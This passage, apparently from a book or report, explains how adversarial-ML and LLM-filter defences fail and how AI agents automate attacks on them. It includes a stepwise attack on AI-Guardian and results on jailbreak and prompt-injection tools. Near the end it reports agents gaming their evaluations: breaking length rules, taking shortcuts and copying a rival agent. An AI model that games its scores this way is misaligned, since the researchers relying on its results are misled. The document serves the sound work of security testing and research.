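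But other defences with modest claims did not last. The reported accuracy of random resizing under attack was only 32.8% on ImageNet, and it fell to zero. MeanSparse had a reported gain of about two points over the model it was added to, and that gain disappeared. Adversarial training does make a network more robust within its perturbation budget, since an undefended network of the same kind keeps almost no accuracy under the same attack.

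Most of the broken defences depended on the attacker failing to find something, such as a usable gradient or a wording that the filter had not seen, so their claims held only until someone looked harder. A smoothing certificate, by contrast, already covers every change within its radius, and a rule in code gives the same answer however many times an attacker tries. A model's own resistance is less reliable against repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in one set of coding tests, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. Adversarial training offers no guarantee, but its designers ran a strong search against the network throughout training, so a later attacker using the same kind of search finds little that is new.

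A claim about a defence must therefore be narrow to last, and attackers can still use methods it doesn't cover. Only adversarial training and randomised smoothing have held up under many years of close study. CaMeL dates from 2025, and the rules around agents have not yet been tested with the kind of search that defeated the filters.

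## What a team must know to deploy a defence

The defences that have lasted make narrow claims, so a team has to work out whether a claim covers the attacks it expects. Installing the defence is usually the easy part. The decisions around it call for some knowledge of machine learning:

1. Who might attack the system, and what can they see and change?
2. Is the defence's reported gain real, or did a weak test produce it?
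3. How suspicious must an input look before the system blocks it?
4. How many extra mistakes on ordinary inputs is the protection worth?
5. Which tests must the team repeat when something changes?

### Planning for the wrong attacker

A team that underestimates attackers leaves itself exposed, but overestimating them wastes money. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) criticises an attack on a system that looks for hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. In the attack, a doctor or nurse hides one improper request among others chosen to look normal. When the attacker knew a full week's log, which averaged about 82,500 requests, these covering requests always escaped detection. When the attacker knew only part of the log, the covering requests escaped 25% of the time.

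Even 30% of the log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe around 140 a week. The attacker also needs access to the detector, which a hospital's IT staff would normally control. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an insider with that access could bypass the detector. A hospital worried about this attack should first restrict who can query the detector before considering a more robust model.

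Teams can also prepare for the wrong kind of attack. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* and asked which attack would hurt them most. The most common answer, given by ten organisations, was poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. Only two chose adversarial examples. Most of the defences described so far would not have protected against poisoning.

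### SABRE and the solid grey picture

A reader can sometimes tell from a paper's own figures that a defence can't work as well as claimed, as with the image defence SABRE. Diallo and Patras claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, when an attacker may change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changes that large can turn every picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than about 10% on the ten digits, as Carlini pointed out in his post on SABRE.

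The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack in a case where accuracy without an attack was 83%. The attacker is always allowed to leave a picture unchanged, so robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy. Diallo and Patras replied that their defence had removed noise from the inputs and so made the classifier more accurate. Carlini answered that, in that case, leaving the pictures unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. The classifier got 17% of unchanged pictures wrong, compared with 6% under their attack.

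The cause was a mistake in the test code. The code used BPDA to approximate the gradient of a step when the real gradient would have worked better. Carlini removed the approximation by changing one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras said that their released code was incomplete, and they published a new version containing a component that the paper did not describe. They said they had left it out of the paper for lack of space and that it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that these statements could not both be true, because the defence failed without the component.

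The new component rounded pixel values. Rounding has no usable gradient, so this time the attack did need BPDA, but the test code left it out. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the revised defence. Diallo and Patras then said the repair needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks for details and asked the conference's programme chairs for help. Diallo and Patras eventually sent him code with far more extensive changes, and he broke that version by disabling a single line.

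The first two breaks required opposite corrections to the use of BPDA. A tester who knows only that BPDA defeats hidden gradients would not know which correction to make. Noticing that the published figures were impossible takes much less skill, and a team could have rejected the paper for that reason without running any code.

The conference's expert reviewers missed both warning signs. A year earlier, according to Carlini, the same conference had accepted a paper claiming that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when each pixel could change by 2.5 on the same scale from 0 to 1. A change of 1 is enough to turn any picture into any other. He suspects reviewers don't realise how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples, and says these reviewers lacked either the knowledge or the time. Two papers are too few to show how often this happens, but they are reason enough that a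 team should check a defence's figures even when a leading conference has accepted the paper.

Eykholt and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that reviewers demand near perfection from defences and reject papers on suspicion of weak testing. Both complaints may be fair, because a reviewer who relies on a general impression instead of checking the figures can reject a sound defence or accept one whose figures are impossible.

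Reports of successful attacks need checking too. Fort found that the first attack on Ensemble everything everywhere exceeded its perturbation budget by up to a factor of 20, so a team that trusted it would have thought the defence even weaker than it was.

### Setting the threshold

A filter usually gives each input a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be before the system blocks it. Suppose an input has a probability $p$ of being an attack. Letting it through costs $p\,C_m$ on average, where $C_m$ is the cost of a missed attack. Blocking it costs $(1-p)\,C_b$, where $C_b$ is the cost of turning away a legitimate user. Blocking is cheaper when

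$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

If wrongly blocking a customer costs $2 and missing an attack costs $198 (both invented figures), the operator should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack.

The filter's score can be far from $p$, though teams can easily confuse the two. For example, a vendor might calibrate the filter on a collection in which half the inputs were attacks, and find that 90% of those scoring 0.9 were attacks. An attack is then nine times as likely as a legitimate input to get that score. If only one in 1,000 of the customer's inputs is an attack, the odds that an input scoring 0.9 is an attack are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. At these costs, the filter should let it through.

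The right threshold in this example is a score of 0.91, but it would be about 0.50 if a missed attack cost ten times as much. Two companies with identical traffic may therefore need very different settings for the same filter, and the vendor's default may suit neither.

This calculation also assumes that attackers have not adapted to the filter. Once they aim for a low score, as in Evans's malware experiment, a low score no longer means that an input is probably harmless.

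### Weighing lost accuracy

A similar calculation can help a team decide whether to use a defence at all. Let $\Delta_c$ be the accuracy it loses on ordinary inputs and $\Delta_r$ the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. If a share $q$ of inputs are attacks, and a mistake on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the defence is worth having when

$$q\,k\,\Delta_r > (1-q)\,\Delta_c$$

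In Bunzel's averages for CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.6 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 53.4%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm only when more than 12% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake on an attacked picture is 100 times as harmful as other mistakes, one attack in about 700 inputs is enough.

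The result depends on the threat model. The 53.4% applies to attackers who make small changes to every pixel. If the real attackers rotate the picture or paste something over it, the team could be accepting thousands of extra mistakes for almost no protection. The formula also leaves out the cost of extra computing and maintenance.

### Retesting after a change

Patching is a basic part of software security, but *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out serious difficulties in applying it to modern machine learning. A patch to an ordinary program may change a few lines, but retraining a model can change every weight and alter how it handles inputs unrelated to the repair. Changes outside the model can also require new tests. Each revision of SABRE added code that needed a different attack, so repeating the old test would have missed the new weakness.

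The team also has to know how much a clean test result proves. Suppose it runs 100 attacks against a new version and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. The test therefore rules out only success rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. At a 3% rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would get through at least once about 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence requires about 3,000 attacks, all of which must fail. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried.

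### What practitioners knew

Studies published between 2020 and 2023 suggest that few teams were equipped to make these decisions. Of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues studied, 25 gave a usable answer about their tools, and 22 of those said they lacked the right ones to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28.) Only five of the 28 had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, so the sample should have been better prepared than most.

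*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of 83 practitioners, carried out in 2020. The survey briefly explained four types of attack, and 24% of participants had heard of none of them. About two thirds said securing their models was important or very important, but they knew no more about the subject than the others. People with higher degrees didn't know more either. Participants who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to know more, though the correlation was moderate (0.36). Most had learned about security through practice or private study, and only 30% had learned about it at university.

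The survey was unpaid, and 94 of the 1,471 people who opened it finished it. Some of the 94 were students, whose answers Boenisch and colleagues removed. People interested in security were probably more likely to finish, so awareness among all practitioners may have been even lower than the survey found.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for the reasons in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewing 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing platform. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Almost none had tried attacking their own models before release, and none monitored them for attacks afterwards.

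The participants' employers ran security courses that covered passwords and phishing emails. Some participants had heard of adversarial attacks only by chance, in a podcast or on social media. Three had encountered the subject at university, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. It was often unclear who was responsible for protecting a model, because machine learning and security staff worked separately and rarely talked to each other. Only one participant, who worked for a military contractor, recalled a task that explicitly took such attacks into account.

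Bieringer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, and nine believed that techniques they already used worked as defences. Thirteen mentioned ordinary security measures such as passwords and encryption, and eight mentioned something that protects the model itself. The measures that protected the model were often just data-processing steps that nobody thought of as security. A colleague could remove such a step to make the system faster without realising that it had protected anything.

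People who know little about these attacks seem to worry less about them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how they perceived the threats. Organisations put more defences in place if they had been exposed to attacks or expected to become a target. An organisation that doesn't monitor its models may never learn of attacks on them, and so may see no reason to start monitoring.

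A newer study weakly supports the same conclusion. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures) but not clearly with one in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). With so few people and six comparisons, the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means almost nothing.

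### Do attackers need machine learning?

These practitioners may have had their priorities right. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and that research has concentrated on the wrong problems. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning from the top four security conferences between 2019 and 2021. In 89% of the papers, the researchers tested only neural networks, and 63% dealt with computer vision. A company whose fraud detector uses decision trees would find little in them about its own system.

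Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that a deployed model is one component of a larger system. Someone who posts spam on Facebook may not learn whether a model blocked it, or when or why, which makes it much harder to find a way through by trial and error. In some network monitoring systems, inputs that match a known attack never reach a model. When the researchers examined web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector, they found no evidence of adversarial examples.

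They also argue from cost. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that criminals spend less on computing an adversarial example than on building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern. One of Bieringer's interviewees described ordinary criminals who had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning but exploited gaps in an AI system to commit fraud.

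Gradient attacks may happen more often than the lack of recorded cases suggests. Mink and colleagues warn that attacks are hard to detect, so reports may undercount them, and none of their participants was looking for them. Among the attacks they list, criminals got past face recognition at the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate victims, and other attackers poisoned the data used by a malware detector so that it flagged harmless files.

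More recent cases fit the claim about gradients fairly well. The clipboard attack on ChatGPT Atlas required knowledge of web pages rather than neural networks, and Struppek and colleagues got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards by reusing a published jailbreak. Users and researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations, so they show which simple attacks work but not which ones criminals prefer. Copying the DeepSeek jailbreak did not require considerable skill, although finding it may have.

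Ordinary security should usually come first, because it helps whatever method the attacker uses. Engineers can limit what a model can access, restrict who can query it and record what it does. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) likewise treats the design of the wider system as a defence, along with the manager's decision about whether a risk is acceptable.

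Eykholt and colleagues suggest watching for attackers while they are still probing a model, because their queries often look very different from normal use. Researchers have paid much less attention to this approach than to changing the model or filtering its inputs, and all 31 defences against altered inputs in IBM's open-source toolbox do one or the other. In experiments, Eykholt and colleagues found that simple checks for such queries stopped existing attacks before they could start, though they concede that these checks may not suit every application.

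The checks work best against an attacker who needs thousands of queries. When Nasr and colleagues attacked language-model agents, their successful searches often took only a few dozen, which could blend in with a busy user's traffic or be spread over several accounts. Most of those searches also used no gradients. A security engineer would therefore be wrong to conclude from Apruzzese and colleagues that a filter needs no adaptive testing. The defender needs some knowledge of machine learning to judge how well a filter will hold, even though attackers may not need any to get past it.

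### Buying a managed filter

Many companies would rather pay someone else to supply this expertise. Ten of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed used machine learning as an online service, and one respondent said they expected the provider to make the service robust. Many security analysts also assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were secure against adversarial attacks, but building a model with these toolkits does not make it more robust.

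A managed filter is a service that checks a customer's inputs or outputs and that its vendor maintains. It can take over much of the update cycle, but not all of the decisions:

| Task | What the vendor can do | What remains for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describe the attacks the filter covers | Decide whether those are the attacks that matter |
| New attacks | Collect examples from many customers | Report misses in its own traffic |
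| Retraining | Train and release new versions | Test each version with its own model and tools |
| Threshold | Supply a default | Choose one that fits its own costs and traffic |
| Damage after a miss | Very little | Limit the model's access to data and tools |

The vendor's main advantage is scale. It can spread the cost of specialists over all its customers, and an attack on one customer can lead to an update that protects the rest. For a small company, the vendor's defence is probably better than a filter the company trains once and then neglects.

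Using the same filter as other companies also helps attackers. They can sign up as customers, use their own account to find an input that gets past the filter, and then use it against someone else. The same input may work at many companies until the vendor responds.

Nor does a well-known vendor guarantee a strong filter. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, Google's Model Armor made almost no difference even to a fixed attack. A customer therefore needs someone who can ask the vendor the right questions and judge the answers:

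- What was the attack success rate on the same model without the filter?
- Did the testers design their attacks for this filter, and how many attempts did they make?
- How often does it block legitimate requests like ours, in the languages our users write in?
- Will we hear about updates before they take effect, and may we attack the filter ourselves to test it?

A vendor that gives only a detection rate on a fixed list of attacks has answered none of them.

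One engineer quoted by Siva Kumar and colleagues did not expect any system to be immune, but wanted to know "what is the worst possible outcome?" The filter's vendor can't answer that, because it depends on what the deployed model is able to do. A missed attack may waste a few minutes if the model only drafts replies for an employee to check, but it could empty an account if the model can make payments.

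## Whether AI systems can supply the expertise

Most teams that deploy machine learning have nobody who could design an adaptive attack on their own system. An AI system with that skill would let companies test filters before buying them and researchers test defences before publishing them, although attackers could use it too.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) then presented a program that searched combinations of techniques from earlier attacks. The program partly rediscovered some hand-made attacks outside its collection and improved on others. But it could only combine techniques that people had given it, and its developers still expected experts to design new types of attack. Language models can write new code, so they might get past this limit.

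### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write all the code for an attack on a published image defence. AI-Guardian had appeared that year at the security conference that also accepted distillation and SABRE. It overwrites certain pixels of every picture with a fixed pattern. The network has learned to give scrambled answers when the pattern is present, such as "3" for every 7, and the operator unscrambles them:

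$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $M$ marks which pixels to keep, $Z$ is the pattern and $P$ the scrambling of the labels. The attacker can see $f$ and query the defended system $g$, but does not know $M$, $Z$ or $P$. The attack recovers them one at a time:

1. Change a single pixel and query the defended system. If the output stays exactly the same, the defence overwrites that pixel. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 785 queries.
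2. In the public network, find the wrong class that each class turns into most easily. Training has made the scrambled answer the easiest mistake.
3. Guess a pattern and adjust it by gradient descent until the public network gives the same outputs as the defended system.

An ordinary gradient attack then works. AI-Guardian's designers had claimed 98% robustness. On the designers' own models, the attack caused 92% of handwritten digits to be classified as the attacker chose and reduced accuracy to zero. The defence fails the second condition that follows from Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker can work out its secrets by querying it.

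GPT-4 contributed none of these ideas. Carlini published the whole conversation, including his mistakes. In one, he asked for code to recover the pattern before he had worked out the scrambling. This could not succeed, but GPT-4 wrote the code anyway, and it ran correctly without recovering the pattern. When an instruction was unclear, GPT-4 produced something instead of asking what he meant, and it repeated types of error that he had already corrected. But it had knowledge of the standard attacks, wrote each piece of code in under a minute and rarely got the routine parts wrong.

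Carlini was certain he could have written the code faster himself. He had also chosen a target he considered obviously insecure. The target's paper reported that attacks succeeded at most 30% of the time even when each pixel could change by 2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is impossible for the same reason as SABRE's figures. GPT-4 wrote the code, but Carlini supplied the expertise by choosing the target, finding the weakness and recognising when an approach had failed.

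### Agents without a director

AutoAdvExBench tests whether an agent can carry out an entire attack on a defence. Carlini and colleagues give the agent the defence's paper and code, a working way to run the defence, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much each picture may be altered. The agent has to return altered pictures that stay within that limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

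The 46 papers whose code still ran supplied 51 real defences, since some had more than one version. Another 24 came from a Google self-study course, whose writers had reimplemented published defences as simply as possible. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the March 2025 version of the paper and the others from the version published at ICML 2025:

| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Real defences broken |
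|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Tests on the teaching versions alone would not have shown this difference.

In the March version, the agent worked through four stages, which show where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck:

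| Stage | Completed, out of 51 real defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence so that a picture goes in and class probabilities come out | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a successful single jump along it | 13 |
| Extend this to projected gradient descent | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures happened in the first stage, before the attack had begun. Many defences altered the input image with complicated Python code that the agent could not convert into the required form. For some randomised defences, the agent produced a correct version but did not recognise it as correct because the outputs never matched exactly. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning toolkit, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not contain. Human attackers also have to deal with complicated code and old software, which the teaching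 versions remove.

Most of the other failures came from hidden gradients. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no usable gradient with a substitute, as BPDA does, but the substitute's gradient was the sum of the image's pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. When gradient masking stalled an attack, the agent never found the right fix, and better knowledge of old software would not have solved this problem.

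People also supplied some of the expertise. General coding agents broke none of the defences, and the success rates above depend on an agent that specialists built around the steps they follow themselves. Giving the agent an earlier paper that attacked the same defence did not help much, which suggests that the models were not simply repeating published attacks.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the highest achievable score is unknown. The collection includes a few forms of adversarial training, which may keep more than half of their accuracy under attack, so even a perfect attacker might score well below 100%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that the original is broken.

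The figures are also old. No AutoAdvExBench result for a 2026 model appears to have been published, and *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's online record of agent runs, includes nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have become much better at related work since then. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), calls the company's Claude Mythos Preview "a step-change over previous frontier models" at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic is judging its own model, and on ordinary software, but Carlini and Nasr, who helped design AutoAdvExBench, co-wrote the post. Current agents very probably break more than 37% of the real defences, though nobody has published how many more.

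### Agents that improve the search itself

*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the different task of writing better programs for attacking language models. These programs are the same type as GCG and need access to the model's weights. The agent read the code and scores of existing methods, wrote a new variant, tested it within a fixed computing budget and checked its score. It repeated this about 100 times per run, mostly without human help.

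The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, began with 33 published methods. Against an open OpenAI model that screens text for safety, the best published method succeeded on 48% of test requests, while the best methods from two separate runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80%. Against the larger version of Meta SecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, the agents' best methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. That test only required making the model output one fixed word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful task. However, the agents had developed their methods on other models, so the methods did not succeed merely because of a quirk of the target.

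Most of the agents' versions only changed settings, and most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods. The few original ideas mainly concerned what to do when a search gets stuck. To test how much the library of published methods mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with only GCG to start from. Opus 4.6's best score worsened from 0.12 to 2.12 (lower is better), and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 1.06 to 6.03. Both were worse than the 1.70 that an ordinary tuning program had reached using the published methods. The agents could still use the internet, and Opus 4.6 found one published method there.

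The results are impressive as engineering, but they do not settle the question Tramèr and colleagues raised. In their attacks on thirteen defences, the hard part was often deciding what the attack should aim for, whereas *Claudini* wrote that goal into the score in advance. The dependence on a library also suggests that such agents will do best against defences that resemble earlier ones, as most do, since the thirteen fell to known techniques.

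### Testing a defence before anyone else does

*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should have to withstand automated attacks of this kind before anyone believes its claims. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the March 2025 tests. At the higher price, attacking all 211 defences in the original collection would cost less than $800 if the code for all of them ran. An agent can also check a single defence without anyone having to write a paper about it.

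Tools for language models are appearing too. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns papers about jailbreaks into attacks that run under the same test conditions, so developers don't have to rebuild each one. *AutoDojo* (2026) searches for prompt injections against a particular agent and defence. With few queries, it succeeded more often than fixed attacks against many defences that had looked strong. Defences worked best when the user specified exactly what to do, and much worse when the request left decisions to material that an attacker could edit. A single average would hide this difference from someone choosing a defence.

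A failed automated attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. By the rough estimate from ICLR 2018, about 75% of defences that pass expert review can be broken. Suppose this also holds for AutoAdvExBench's real defences, and that all the successes of the combined agents were genuine. They broke 37% and failed on 63%, so the chance that a defence they failed on is still breakable would be

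$$\frac{0.75-0.37}{1-0.37} \approx 60\%$$

If a defence survived attacks by these agents, the probability that it is breakable would therefore fall only from 75% to 60%. Surviving a stronger agent would be better evidence that the defence is robust, but researchers can't say how much better until they have measured how often that agent misses weaknesses that experts find.

Weak tests could still easily mislead in 2026. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested hand-designed adaptive injections on three recent models and found that they succeeded between 2.1% and 5.6% of the time. It concludes that attacks now lag behind defences. But on one of these models, GPT-5 Mini, the search by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded in 75% of cases on a different benchmark. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that the low rates may reflect weak attacks as much as strong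 models.

Developers can also use automated attacks for training. *CoDeL* (2026) trains a defender against attacks that evolve along with it. *AutoDojo*'s attacks then succeeded against the trained defender 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against Meta SecAlign. The approach is promising because it resembles adversarial training, which has the best record among image defences. But the test is not very demanding. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign on agent tasks, so *AutoDojo* may find only a small part of the successful attacks that a stronger search would. Training also requires many different attacks, so *AutoPI* (2026) argues that red-teaming programs should aim for variety as well as a high success rate.

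### Breaking it sooner

Attackers benefit from the same tools. *AutoRISE* (2026) had a coding agent rewrite its own red-teaming program, and the resulting strategies worked across five families of models. The agent did better when it could change the program itself than when it could only choose from a library of strategies or adjust settings. Defenders should therefore expect attackers to change their method, not only their wording, when a filter blocks them. The only feedback *AutoDojo* needs is whether an attempt succeeded, which a real attacker can often observe. *Claudini*'s methods require the model's weights, so they are less of a danger to hosted services, but anyone can apply them to an open-weight model.

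A defender who runs these tools before release can find and repair the weaknesses that an attacker with the same tools would find later. OpenAI and Google already search their own agents for weaknesses this way. Defenders also have the weights and the design, which outsiders often lack. But this advantage depends on being able to make repairs. Protected photographs and published weights cannot be repaired after release, so better automation from then on helps only the attacker.

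Whether automation leaves a hosted service more exposed depends on whether it speeds up attacks or repairs more. In the earlier example, a new attack appeared 30 days after each repair and a repair took 10 days, so the system was exposed 25% of the time. If automation makes both ten times faster, a new attack appears after 3 days and a repair takes 1 day, so exposure stays at 25%. If attacks become ten times faster but repairs only twice as fast, exposure rises to $5/(3+5)$, or about 63%. An AI agent can write training examples quickly, but a company still has to check that an update does not block ordinary users, and this check may take longer than writing the examples.

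None of these experiments measured both attack and defence in a live service over time. The evidence that automation makes attacks stronger and lets attackers mount them with fewer resources is more direct than the evidence that it makes deployed systems safer.

### What still needs a person

In all these experiments, people had already decided what the attacker wanted and was allowed to do. AutoAdvExBench sets a standard limit on how much the attacker can change each type of picture, and *Claudini* fixes the length of the attack text. An agent that starts with these decisions already made doesn't help a hospital decide whether a doctor could see a full week's access log.

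People also have to check that a success is real, because an agent may raise its score without doing the intended work. After about 95 versions in one *Claudini* run, Claude began using attack texts longer than the rules allowed and searching for random starting points that happened to score well. Its score improved, but the attacks did not work better on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that solved the practice task without producing a better attack method, and the researchers told it to stop using it. In another run, an agent copied from a competing agent on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop the run and go back to an earlier point.

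Testing on cases the agent has never seen catches much of this. It works especially well for pictures, where a program can measure how much the picture was changed and compare the model's answer with the correct label. With a jailbreak, someone still has to judge whether the model's answer would help an attacker.
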